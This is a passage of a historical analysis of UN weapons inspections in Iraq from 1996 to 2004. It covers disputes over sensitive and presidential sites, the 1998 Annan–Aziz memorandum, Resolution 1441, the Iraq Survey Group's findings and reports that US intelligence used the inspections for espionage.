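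The site turned out to belong to the Special Republican Guard, which used it for transport and communications. Iraqi officials acknowledged that vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious, and said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars that resembled Scud missiles in size and shape. This could have been true and was easy to check, so the inspectors asked where the pillars were now.

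The inspectors returned in August. Iraq delayed them again and would not let their helicopter fly over the site to secure it, and at least two vehicles left before the team got in. Iraq also refused to show them the pillars. This refusal is more revealing than the original story, because concrete pillars are not secret and showing them would have helped Iraq's case. But it doesn't prove that the vehicles carried missiles. General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, then declared that Iraq would allow no more inspections or interviews on the subject.

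In Baghdad later that month, Aziz asked UNSCOM to suspend its concealment inspections, at least temporarily. Ekéus refused, as he reported in *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (1996). Iraq again promised immediate access to all sites.

### Smoke over the river, 1997

The dispute resumed in June 1997, when Iraq refused entry to three more sites. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Aziz complained that UNSCOM was using its facilities as "a cover" for finding out how Iraq protected its leaders. The complaint had some substance, because inspectors who study how the president's guards move and communicate will learn things useful to someone planning to kill him, whatever the inspectors intend. UNSCOM admitted in October 1997 that the investigation had put it "at the intersection of legitimate security functions in Iraq" and its own most important duty.

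In September a team looking for chemical and biological weapons tested the freeze three times in five days. On 13 September an Iraqi officer aboard a helicopter manhandled an UNSCOM inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside a site Iraq had declared sensitive. The four inspectors who entered the site found signs that someone had moved or taken away documents. Iraq failed to freeze another site on 15 September. Aziz described these incidents as small and unintended, and said he had given orders to follow the modalities.

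On 17 September, the day he wrote this, the team waited 50 minutes outside a sensitive site in central Baghdad for the senior official. The inspectors filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping waste cans full of ash into a nearby river. UNSCOM considered the inspection void and acknowledged that it could not know what Iraq had hidden or destroyed at such sites. The papers may have contained lawful secrets, such as the names of informants, but burning them still broke the rules of the freeze.

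Even when the inspectors got in, they often learned little. In June Iraq had refused to let them into the M4 Directorate, which ran clandestine operations for the intelligence service. When they entered on 29 September, the director told them that it did only research and analysis and had nothing to do with buying banned goods. UNSCOM had information to the contrary, but after Iraq had had more than three months' warning, it could not expect to find proof in the directorate's files.

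The modalities did bring some improvement. The 50-minute wait was much shorter than the 17-hour wait in March 1996, and inspectors entered security buildings that Iraq had previously kept closed. UNSCOM carried out more than 170 inspections with visiting teams and 700 with resident monitors between April and October 1997, and it acknowledged that most took place without hindrance. But these totals cover all kinds of sites, including many factories and laboratories that Iraq had no objection to showing. In the compliance annex to its October 1997 report, UNSCOM complained that Iraq was following the modalities selectively. In December Butler told Aziz that they "had not worked". The US assessment also found that Iraq had used them to delay and limit access.

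### How long a freeze must hold

A short delay is harmless only if it is shorter than the time needed to remove the evidence. For files, that time can be estimated roughly:

minutes to clear the files = minutes for the order to arrive + (boxes × minutes per round trip ÷ people carrying)

Suppose a building holds 20 boxes of weapons files. The order to remove them takes five minutes to reach the right corridor, and four clerks then carry the boxes out of an unwatched back door, each taking one box per four-minute round trip. They remove an average of one box a minute, so half the boxes are gone 15 minutes after the inspectors arrive, and all of them after 25. With 16 clerks, all the boxes are gone after ten minutes. A single important folder could be gone in six or seven.

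During the wait on 17 September 1997, the four clerks could have emptied the building twice. Even a strict deadline for the official would not have solved the problem, because nobody can count on a senior official to cross Baghdad in five minutes. The freeze therefore has to hold for the whole wait, whether ten minutes or 50, and a lapse of a few minutes can be enough to lose the most important papers.

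Staff at a site may also start removing material before the inspectors reach the gate. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, told reporters in November 1997 that Iraq watched the inspectors closely and had an early warning system, according to the United Nations (1997). If a checkpoint on the road gives the clerks ten minutes' notice, the archive in the first example is gone fifteen minutes after the team arrives. Duelfer also said that U-2 aircraft had seen vehicles converge on one site and remove items while Iraq detained inspectors at another. Freezing one building does not protect evidence in a second building that belongs to the same concealment system.

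Ekéus's solution was to watch the exits and monitor the site from a helicopter. This stops staff from carrying boxes out, as long as the state lets the helicopter fly, which Iraq refused to do in August 1996. To stop staff from burning material inside, someone has to be in the building from the first minute. Iraq agreed only in December 1997 that the chief inspector and an Iraqi escort could enter immediately to check that the freeze was being observed.

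## Dealing with a whole class of closed sites: Iraq's presidential sites, 1997–1998

The 1996 modalities gave inspectors slow access to the sites that Iraq called sensitive. According to the United Nations chronology, Iraq kept UNSCOM out of three sites altogether in September and October 1997, saying they were "presidential sites" and out of bounds.

A separate dispute then interrupted the inspections. On 29 October Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM, and on 13 November it ordered them out. Richard Butler withdrew most of his staff, and Russia negotiated their return a week later. In December he went to Baghdad, with the Security Council's support, to find out which places Iraq would open.

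### Five classes of site

Butler met Tariq Aziz on 14 and 15 December. Aziz told him that Iraq recognised five classes of site, which Butler set out in his report to the United Nations:

| Class | What Iraq put in it | Access Iraq offered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, military warehouses, army camps | Unrestricted |
| National security | Republican Guard, Special Republican Guard, intelligence and security agencies | Under the 1996 modalities, but never to "the most secret rooms" |
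| Presidential and sovereign | Places where the president lived or worked, headquarters of ministries | None, and no flights overhead |
| Civilian | Civilian sites and private homes | Only if the owner agreed |
| Foreign | Foreign companies, embassies, diplomats' homes | UNSCOM would have to ask the occupants |

Only the first class was open on the terms the Council had set in 1991. The fourth class mattered more than it seems to, because Iraq said it had no legal authority even to ask owners for permission. Two years earlier, UNSCOM had collected Iraq's hidden weapons documents from a chicken farm, the sort of place an owner could have closed to inspectors by refusing permission.

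The third class, presidential sites, was the most serious. Butler offered to discuss special arrangements for them that would take Iraq's security and dignity into account. Aziz replied that no arrangement could do so. Butler then asked for a list or a map, so that the Council could see how much of the country Iraq wanted to exclude. Aziz refused, saying that a map would help the United States bomb the sites, though he added that everybody, including local diplomats, knew where they were. He said he would provide a map if Butler got a written guarantee from the Council's president that no such bombing would ever happen.

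Aziz said that the Council's own statement of 3 December justified Iraq's position because it referred to respect for Iraq's national security, sovereignty and dignity. UNSCOM had first accepted such wording in the joint statement of 1994, as a promise about how inspectors would behave, but Aziz was now using it to keep them out.

Butler was more flexible about the second class. The chief inspector and the senior Iraqi official at the gate would agree on the number of inspectors case by case, in proportion to the size of the site, rather than being limited to four. Iraq would shorten the delays at road checkpoints and at the gate, and let the chief inspector in at once to check the freeze. Butler proposed testing these changes for about a month.

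The Council met for six minutes on 22 December. In a statement printed in full in the United Nations' *Presidential Statement Says Failure To Provide Access Unacceptable* (1997), it called the denial of immediate, unconditional access to "any site or category of sites" a clear violation of its resolutions. The statement contained no deadline or threat.

### The January talks

On 13 January 1998 Iraq blocked an UNSCOM team led by Scott Ritter, an American who ran the investigation into how Iraq hid its weapons. Iraq said the team had too many American and British members. Butler would not accept limits on inspectors' nationalities and withdrew the team three days later, according to Diamond and Leklem in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*.

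Butler returned to Baghdad on 19 January. The United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) contains his account of the talks and the results of the month's test. A few times, Iraq had let more than four inspectors into a sensitive site, and the delays at the gate were shorter. But Iraqi officials had questioned chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise and about what they were looking for. Inside some sites, Iraqi staff had moved ahead of the inspectors, possibly to "cleanse" the rooms. Aziz called the questions natural curiosity after seven years of inspections. He added that when Iraq wanted to stop an inspection, it made a political decision to do so and accepted the consequences.

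Aziz now said that there were eight presidential sites, in four provinces. Each was a walled compound with many buildings, not just a palace. Butler suggested separate treatment for the rooms where the president lived and worked. Inspectors would be able to enter the surrounding warehouses and security buildings under the ordinary rules for sensitive sites. The offer was sensible, because a president's bedroom raises very different security concerns from a warehouse 500 metres away. Aziz proposed instead that UNSCOM stop discussing or inspecting any of these sites until April. Butler answered that only the Council could order that.

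Aziz also asked whether UNSCOM really believed that Iraq would hide anthrax in the president's residences. Even if it had, he said, wouldn't it have moved the anthrax by now, given the uproar? He meant this as a reason not to inspect, but Iraq's own refusal had given it months to move anything it liked.

### The memorandum of 23 February

By mid-February the United States and its allies had sent more than 30,000 military personnel, 20 warships and 400 combat aircraft to the Gulf, Diamond and Leklem reported. Russia and China opposed an attack. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, decided to go to Baghdad himself, but first sent a small team under the UN official Staffan de Mistura to find out what was in dispute.

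The surveyors worked with two UNSCOM specialists from 15 to 18 February, using Iraqi maps and satellite positioning. Annan sent their report to the Council as an addendum to his *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). The eight sites covered 31.5 square kilometres, about a third of it artificial lakes. The largest, Radwaniyah, covered 17.8 square kilometres. De Mistura said in the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Head of Technical Team's Mission to Identify Iraqi Presidential Sites* (1998) that the sites had about 1,058 structures, including temporary ones. Most of the compounds consisted of guesthouses, villas and staff quarters. Only the Republican Palace grounds in Baghdad held large government offices and a military headquarters.

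Annan let Council delegations, including the American one, consult the maps. Aziz had refused to release a map in January, saying it would help American bombers. Either he had exaggerated that danger or the threat of an attack outweighed it.

Annan and Aziz signed a memorandum of understanding on 23 February. Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" everywhere, and UNSCOM repeated its undertaking to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns. The memorandum named the eight presidential sites, gave their surveyed boundaries and set special procedures for them. All other places remained under UNSCOM's existing procedures. Iraq therefore gave up its December demand to close the headquarters of every ministry to inspectors, which was a substantial retreat.

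Inspectors would enter the eight sites as part of a new Special Group of senior diplomats and experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Annan chose Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who was the UN's head of disarmament, to lead it with the title of Commissioner. The detailed rules, in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), worked as follows:

1. The head of UNSCOM or the IAEA decided that a site needed inspecting, chose the date and time, and named the experts and their leader.
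2. The Commissioner, once told of the date, assigned at least two diplomats to the team.
3. The Commissioner notified Iraq, at a time that the head of UNSCOM or the IAEA chose, and stated how many people were coming.
4. Inside, the experts had their usual rights. They had to consider Iraq's comments about entering a particular building, but they made the decision themselves. The diplomats observed whether everyone was applying the rules in good faith.
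5. The Commissioner wrote the report, and UNSCOM's chairman submitted it to the Council through the Secretary-General. The diplomats could report directly to the Commissioner, who could take their concerns to Annan.

These rules required no minimum notice, so a surprise inspection was still possible. But a visit would be harder to keep secret, because UNSCOM had to tell the Commissioner and the team could not set out without two diplomats. The memorandum's procedures applied to "initial and subsequent entries", but it did not specify how many subsequent entries there could be, or for how many years.

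The UN Security Council endorsed the memorandum on 2 March 1998 in *Resolution 1154*. The resolution warned that any violation of the duty to give access would have "severest consequences for Iraq", but did not specify the consequences or who would decide on them.

In the second week of March, UNSCOM tested the promise of ordinary access by arriving at several sensitive sites at short notice. The inspectors got in, and they entered the Ministry of Defence for the first time (Leklem 1998, *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'*).

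### A thousand buildings in eight days

The Special Group visited the eight sites between 26 March and 2 April. It included about 70 inspectors and 20 diplomats, under Dhanapala and Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman. The Council received the two men's reports with Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). Dhanapala's report mostly describes misunderstandings that were resolved through courtesy, while Duelfer's lists problems that he expected to recur.

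The inspectors were there to record where each building was and what it was for. Duelfer wrote that this was neither a search nor a surprise, and that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. The three entry teams entered about 1,000 buildings in eight days, or about 42 per team per day. In a ten-hour day, that allows about 14 minutes per building. The actual time must have been shorter, because the drive to Basrah alone took more than six hours.

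The convoys could stretch for more than a kilometre, and Iraqi officials often outnumbered the inspectors by five to one inside the buildings. Inspectors sometimes asked their escorts to wait outside so that the team could work. When nobody could find a key, the Iraqis were often willing to break down the door, even a steel one.

Iraq raised national security objections to aerial photography, satellite positioning devices, sketches of buildings and the examination of computers. The photography caused the worst dispute. Duelfer refused to continue without it, and the Iraqis appealed to Annan's representatives and then to Annan, who supported Duelfer. Iraq then allowed the photography, but it had learned that it could appeal an on-site inspector's decision to the Secretary-General.

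Most of the buildings were empty. Outside Baghdad, Duelfer's team found no documents or computers. In Baghdad it found a few of each in some government offices, but the Republican Palace, including the president's own area, had been cleared. Iraq said it had moved everything out in case of an air attack.

### What an announced visit could have found

Iraq's explanation was believable. With 400 combat aircraft nearby, any government would have moved its papers out of its leader's palaces. But a government with a weapons archive would have moved that too and given the same explanation, so inspectors could learn almost nothing from the empty rooms about whether Iraq had such an archive.

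The visit could have revealed things that cannot be removed in a month, such as a production hall, a tunnel or contamination in the ground. The inspectors took soil samples and examined underground drains at one site. An UNSCOM official told Leklem that the inspectors had been able to judge whether the buildings were suitable for making or storing banned weapons. In February, de Mistura's UNSCOM colleagues had noticed air vents that might have served hidden basements, but found that each one led to a fireplace.

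But Diamond and Leklem wrote that UNSCOM had wanted access to these compounds to look for documents and computer data. Staff can remove files from a building in minutes, and Iraq had a month. Iraq nevertheless treated the outcome as proof of its innocence. "The result was zero because all the allegations...were false," according to an Iraqi statement quoted by the Acronym Institute. Inspectors would also have found nothing if the allegations had been true and Iraq had used the month to remove the evidence.

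The survey itself was the more useful product. With maps, photographs and some knowledge of each building's purpose, a later team could go straight to the rooms that interested it. It would still have to stop Iraq from moving files between buildings in the meantime, which would be much harder in a compound than in a single office block. Radwaniyah's boundary would be about 17 kilometres long even if the site were a perfect square. The survey would therefore help only if inspectors could return without a month's warning.

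### Had Iraq opened the sites or secured an exemption?

Butler welcomed the memorandum and told reporters that it would strengthen UNSCOM's work, according to the news agency IPS. He had some reason to, since Aziz had called the ban on entering presidential sites absolute in December, and by April inspectors had walked through all eight. Duelfer counted the precedent among the mission's main benefits. On 6 May Butler told the Council that access had improved enough to end a travel ban on Iraqi officials, and the Council welcomed the improvement eight days later.

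Critics, including some former inspectors, saw the deal as a success for Iraq's campaign to discredit the inspections. Ritter resigned on 26 August. In his letter to Butler (quoted by the Arms Control Association, an American research group), he condemned Annan for letting his office become "a sounding board for Iraqi grievances, real or imagined". He also blamed the Council and the United States for failing to insist on access. On 27 August, The Washington Post reported, citing American and diplomatic sources, that US officials had contacted Butler at least six times since November 1997 to prevent planned inspections.

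Duelfer's report is better evidence for the critics than Ritter's letter, because Duelfer considered the mission a success and still recorded how the diplomats had changed it. Some diplomats argued with the experts and took Iraq's side. Iraq also insisted that no inspector enter a building without a diplomat present, although the rules did not require this. The inspectors could comply because 20 diplomats were available. But a surprise search by several small teams would need a diplomat for each team, and Duelfer expected that finding them would spoil the surprise.

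Duelfer wanted Iraq to give 24 hours' notice of any change to the sites' boundaries. General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, asked him to leave this out of the document they were signing because it would imply a continuing right of entry. Rashid said Iraq had agreed only to a series of visits that would end. Duelfer disagreed but dropped the clause, and he warned the Council that the question of continuing access had only been postponed.

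The memorandum was better than what Iraq had offered in December, and Annan got it without a war. It replaced an open-ended class of sites with eight mapped ones, and it gave the inspectors the final decision on where to go inside them. The drawback was that Iraq now knew exactly which places had extra protection, and the Council had approved the list. Only a second, unannounced visit could have shown whether the sites were really open.

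### The breakdown

UNSCOM did not get that far. *Profound New Deadlock in Iraq* (Acronym Institute, 1998) reports that by the end of August Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections of new and suspected sites, though routine monitoring largely continued. The United Nations recorded that Iraq stopped cooperating with the monitors as well on 31 October, and that UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November. Iraq backed down three days later, and President Clinton called off a missile strike. The inspectors returned on 17 November for a last series of visits, after which Butler was to report on whether Iraq was cooperating.

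On 9 December Iraqi officials blocked a team of inspectors at the Baghdad headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party and demanded a written list of what they were looking for (IPS, *Iraq Again Obstructs UN Arms Inspectors*, 1998). The building was not one of the eight presidential sites for which Iraq had negotiated special protection, so under the memorandum the ordinary procedures applied, and these did not require inspectors to give reasons.

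Butler's report of 15 December described other obstacles. Iraq had refused one inspection because it fell on a Friday, and had placed conditions on photographing bombs, citing national security. It had also kept inspectors out of a site occupied by an Iranian opposition group, a kind of site Aziz had classed as foreign a year earlier. At the headquarters of the Special Security Organization, someone had removed all the relevant material before the inspectors arrived, according to Butler's report as quoted by IPS. Butler concluded that Iraq had prepared some sites to defeat the inspections. He cut the series short, and his teams visited no presidential sites.

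Diplomats in Baghdad doubted that some of the incidents were major infringements, according to Reuters' *UNSCOM Inspectors Resume Full-Scale Operations in Iraq*, and Annan told the Council that UNSCOM's report gave "a mixed picture". A refusal on a Friday was minor, but the refusal at the party headquarters was more serious, because Iraq had promised unconditional access less than a month before and could have let the team in without giving up anything that the memorandum protected.

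On 8 December Annan had told the French parliament that any military intervention needed the Council's approval. Madeleine Albright, by then US Secretary of State, rejected that view, and Resolution 1154 had not settled the matter. The United States and Britain began air strikes on 16 December. Annan called it "a sad day for the United Nations, and for the world" (United Nations 1999). UNSCOM carried out no more inspections, and its successor, UNMOVIC, did not begin work in Iraq until November 2002.

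## Removing the exemptions and learning what they had protected: Iraq, 2002–2004

For nearly three years, Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors. On 16 September 2002, after pressure from the United States and appeals from Arab governments, it agreed to accept them without conditions. Two weeks later Hans Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA met an Iraqi delegation in Vienna to settle the practical details.

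The Iraqis agreed to immediate and unrestricted access everywhere except at the eight presidential sites. The 1998 memorandum still governed those sites because the Security Council had endorsed it and had never reversed that decision, which only the Council could do. According to Scoop's *UN, Iraq end two days of talks on practical arrangements*, Blix answered American and British objections by saying, "We are not changing the law that is adopted by the United Nations."

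Blix had not seen the special procedures as a serious obstacle. In *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification in Arms Control* (2000), he told trainee inspectors that some sites could have their own procedures as long as there were "no sanctuaries". But inspectors visiting a palace would still have needed diplomats with them, which made a surprise visit harder.

### Resolution 1441, clause by clause

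The Council removed the exemption on 8 November 2002, when it adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously. USINFO's *Security Council Tightens Iraqi Disarmament Regime* (2002) contains the full text, along with a letter from Blix and ElBaradei that the Council made binding on Iraq. Most of the clauses on access answer an obstacle that UNSCOM had met:

| Earlier obstacle | What the Council decided in 2002 |
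|---|---|
| Special procedures at presidential sites | Access "equal to that at other sites", notwithstanding Resolution 1154 |
| No more than four inspectors in a sensitive site | Inspectors set the size of the team |
| Iraq controlled the freeze | Inspectors could declare exclusion zones around a site |
| Iraq blocked helicopters and threatened aircraft | Free use of aircraft, with or without pilots |
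| Iraqi officials took documents back | Inspectors could seize documents and take them abroad |
| Iraqi officials sat in on interviews | Private interviews, inside or outside Iraq |

The Council used the word "notwithstanding" to override its own endorsement of the 1998 memorandum without reopening talks with Baghdad. The new powers also applied "notwithstanding prior understandings", a phrase that covered the 1996 modalities.

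An exclusion zone could include the area around a site and the roads leading to it, and Iraq had to suspend all ground and air movement in the zone. This was a great improvement on a freeze that Iraq ran itself, but it still depended on Iraqi soldiers obeying, because the inspectors were unarmed.

The clause on interviews had a different weakness. It allowed inspectors to question anyone without an Iraqi official in the room, and to help witnesses and their families leave the country. But even though the Council could order Iraq to permit such interviews, engineers could still refuse them out of fear.

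The most disputed clause, paragraph 4, defined a further "material breach", the finding that might open the way to war. Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully" with the resolution would be a further breach. According to Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, some governments thought an omission was enough, while others also wanted evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

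Blix and ElBaradei had to report any interference at once, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council recalled having warned Iraq of "serious consequences", but did not define them. According to the Acronym Institute, American and British diplomats deliberately worded the resolution so that it did not explicitly require a second one before the use of force. The Council had therefore agreed in detail on where inspectors could go, but had not settled what to do if doubts remained after they had inspected everything.

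### Into the palaces

Inspections began on 27 November. Six days later the inspectors tested the clause on presidential sites at the Sajud palace in Baghdad. Iraq's UN ambassador, Aldouri (2002), reported in *Identical letters dated 3 December 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* that 23 inspectors arrived at 8.55, some of them at the rear gate. They asked to enter at nine and received permission two minutes later. They split into six groups, went through all the buildings, surveyed the rooms for radiation and left at 10.30. The IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002) gives a similar account, adding that the inspectors froze the site to stop anyone leaving, although senior Iraqi officials could enter. Iraq had had more than a month to prepare for the same kind of visit in 1998.

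Iraq argued that the inspectors could not have been looking for weapons because they had worn no masks or protective clothing. It added that hundreds of guests had attended banquets at the palace, most recently two days earlier. General Hossam Mohammed Amin, who ran Iraq's monitoring directorate, called the search "unnecessary" and "unjustified", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inspecting Iraq*. The banquets were a fair argument that the palace did not store nerve gas. But Demetrius Perricos, who led the UNMOVIC team, said it was looking for documents, the IAEA reported, and that would not require protective gear.

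At the next presidential compound, the inspectors waited 15 minutes, long enough to empty a safe, while Iraqi officials sought permission from "higher authority". They then spent four hours searching two office complexes and opening safes, Fox News reported.

Official counts of the inspections differ. Squassoni counted more than 750 inspections at 550 sites by UNMOVIC and the IAEA combined. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), which drew on UNMOVIC's final figures, counted 731 inspections at 411 sites by UNMOVIC and 237 at 148 sites by the IAEA. Together, these make 968 inspections at 559 sites, or fewer sites if both bodies visited some of the same ones. Squassoni's number of sites fits the combined total, but her number of inspections is close to UNMOVIC's alone. If the total was 968, inspectors averaged nearly nine inspections a day for 16 weeks.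 Of UNMOVIC's 411 sites, 88 were new to inspectors.

Iraq received no notice of UNMOVIC's visits and opened the doors promptly in almost every case, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). UNMOVIC saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew where the inspectors were going. However, the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the invasion, wrote that Iraqi intelligence officers had orders to contact sites before inspectors arrived. It cited information from a foreign government. The orders do not show that any warning came in time, but inspectors would have had trouble detecting a discreet telephone call.

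Iraq held out longer over aircraft and witnesses. Until 10 February 2003, it refused to guarantee the safety of U-2 surveillance flights without extra conditions. The first flight took place a week later. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. In January, the first 11 people it approached all insisted on speaking at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an official present. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing forbidden.

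Neither inspectorate interviewed anyone abroad, although by March both were preparing to request such interviews. Charles Duelfer argued that witnesses needed a safe place to live after talking. In remarks quoted by Squassoni, he wrote that if UNSCOM had had 100 green cards (US residence permits) to give away, "it could have quickly accounted for the weapons programs".

### Open doors and missing evidence

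On 27 January Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council that Iraq had cooperated "rather well" on process. It had let inspectors into every site they wanted to see, including private homes and presidential sites, and had delayed them only once. He was less satisfied with its cooperation on substance. He said it was "not enough to open doors" and that Iraq should also either present banned items for destruction or provide evidence that they no longer existed.

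Anthrax was one of Blix's examples. Iraq said that it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in the summer of 1991, but it had little evidence of the production and no convincing evidence of the destruction. Its 12,000-page declaration of December 2002 included a document it had submitted before, now with renumbered pages and without a table showing the import of about 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq's foreign minister replied that Iraq had declared all its imports of growth media. "This is not evidence," Blix told the Council. Inspecting more palaces could not establish how much anthrax Iraq had made before 1991.

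From the end of January, Iraq made more effort. It dug up bomb remains at a site where it said that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents. Including the bombs UNSCOM had excavated earlier, inspectors could account for 128 of them. This supported part of Iraq's story, but the remains could not show how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed.

The inspectors also found some violations. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres in a test, 33 more than the limit, and UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles. It also found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons. In a scientist's home, inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents, many on enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said that researchers sometimes took work home, but Blix suspected that officials were hiding papers in private houses.

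The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) summarises UNMOVIC's conclusions after the invasion. Its inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes, and no significant quantities of prohibited items from before the 1991 ceasefire. But they had not shortened the long list of items that Iraq could not account for. Blix warned the Council against concluding that something existed "just because it is unaccounted for".

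### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, investigators could search buildings without the Iraqi government's permission and question the country's former leaders in prison. The Iraq Survey Group, staffed by the United States, Britain and Australia, did both. Its first head was David Kay, who had refused to give up the documents in the Baghdad car park in 1991. According to the Acronym Institute, he reported in October 2003 that the group had found a secret network of laboratories suitable for chemical and biological weapons research, but no weapons or active programmes. Duelfer took over in 2004 and published the group's main report that September.

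*Regime Strategic Intent*, a summary of the report's key findings, concludes that Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction was "essentially destroyed in 1991". Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once the UN lifted sanctions, but he had no written plan and no staff working on one. The group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991. It found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, but none had reached production. The Iraq Inquiry noted that Duelfer left open a small possibility that some weapons remained.

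Large weapons stocks therefore cannot explain why Iraq closed its presidential sites in 1997. But the security services had hidden real evidence in the early 1990s. The Special Republican Guard concealed missiles, uranium enrichment equipment and technical documents on all the weapons programmes. From 1993 one of its colonels kept the nuclear weapons programme's papers in a Baghdad safe house near the Republican Palace. When Hussein Kamel fled in 1995, the colonel moved the papers out of the city and his men spent nearly two days burning them. They had destroyed about a quarter when new orders came to take the rest to Kamel's chicken farm. Inspectors who saw the boxes there noticed pebbles in the dust on top, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed.

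The same services also hid papers that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization said that Saddam's son Qusay had instructed them to hide his father's orders, war plans, staff lists, financial data and anything about the family whenever inspectors came. Officers took the papers home and brought them back after the inspectors left.

To an inspector at the gate, this would have looked like the concealment of a weapons archive. The officers' account gives an innocent explanation for some of the hurried removals that UNSCOM saw in the 1990s, but it does not show which ones were innocent. The officers also had a motive to say that they had hidden only lawful secrets, and the group warned that many prisoners feared prosecution and shifted blame to people who were dead or out of reach. But the group's failure to find weapons makes the officers'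 story easier to believe on this point.

### Why Iraq had obstructed the inspectors

Real concealment best explains Iraq's behaviour until 1995. Concern for Saddam's safety explains much of its later behaviour, because the inspectors' search led to the people who guarded him. Iraqi intelligence believed that all foreigners in the inspections were spying on Saddam's security or looking for military secrets.

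Neither explanation accounts for Iraq's refusal to hand over a document that an UNSCOM inspector found in a safe at Iraqi Air Force headquarters in July 1998. It recorded how many bombs, including chemical bombs, Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials first agreed to let the chief inspector copy it, then took it out of the inspector's hands. Asked about the refusal after the 2003 war, Tariq Aziz said, "it was a matter of our national security".

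The document was more than ten years old and concerned a war that had ended. Amin, the head of the monitoring directorate, told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had withheld it for fear that Iran would use written proof of chemical attacks to claim compensation. The national security claim in this case protected Iraq from the legal consequences of its past conduct. Amin also said that the brigadier responsible had more than an hour to hide the document while the inspectors waited outside, and that a court sent him to prison for failing to do so. Saddam then ordered a committee to clear records of past programmes out of Iraq's military factories. Iraq was still hiding records in 1998, long after it had destroyed most of the weapons.

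Iraq's obstruction was probably not meant mainly to make Iran think Saddam still had chemical weapons, although that is a popular explanation. The group's findings give it only limited support. The group concluded that Iran was the main reason Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal, and that he needed to portray a strong military to deter his enemies. But a leader can want weapons in the future without pretending to have them now. Iraq denied having any, and in late 2002 it let inspectors search its palaces on television, which does not fit well with a bluff. Some Iraqi leaders may still have welcomed the doubt about whether Iraq had such weapons.

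Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer offered another explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on records of Saddam's government. A state that has cheated can admit little, in which case inspectors go on searching, or admit a lot, which confirms that it lied and gives them reason to look for more. She also argued that Iraq's leaders struggled to agree on how open to be and could not count on frightened subordinates to obey orders to cooperate.

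The Iraq Survey Group's evidence fits this account well. After the disclosures of 1995, inspections became more aggressive, and Iraq learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions. Officials made weapons scientists sign promises to surrender their documents, and those who kept any could face death. One minister said his scientists responded by handing over rooms full of papers, which suggests that many had stayed hidden despite earlier orders.

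The Air Force document that inspectors had asked for also made Iraq's position look worse when Iraq finally gave it to UNMOVIC. It showed that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, not the 19,500 it had declared. Blix told the Council that 6,500 bombs, which could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were now unaccounted for.

Iraq had largely created this dilemma by destroying weapons in secret in 1991 and keeping almost no records. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, told the group that the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait. By 2002, officials who truthfully said the weapons were gone had few documents to prove it.

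### The spying complaint

Iraq had long said that UNSCOM was a cover for American espionage, and part of this was true. In January 1999, weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM's work had helped the United States eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. US officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM.

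Scott Ritter, who had run the search for Iraq's concealment system, described UNSCOM's eavesdropping in his book *Endgame* (1999) and in interviews. UNSCOM had begun to intercept the Iraqi security services' communications with help from several governments, including Israel's. The inspectors hoped to overhear the orders if an inspection prompted the guards to move hidden material. According to Ritter, the United States took control of the operation in 1998 and stopped sharing the results properly with UNSCOM.

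American officials acknowledged that they had helped UNSCOM collect intelligence on concealment but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government, though the two purposes were hard to separate in practice. Richard Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone.

It is less clear how far this intelligence guided the bombing of December 1998. William Arkin, a military analyst, wrote in The Washington Post that about half of the 100 or so targets belonged to Saddam's leadership and security apparatus, which UNSCOM had spent years studying, and he believed that information from the inspections had helped planners choose them. That is plausible, but the planners also had satellites, defectors and other sources. Squassoni wrote that Iraq had accused inspectors of gathering intelligence, in some cases to improve the targeting of air strikes, and that some of its claims, which she did not specify,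 "were substantiated". There is good evidence that intelligence was collected through UNSCOM, but no public evidence shows how many targets came from it.

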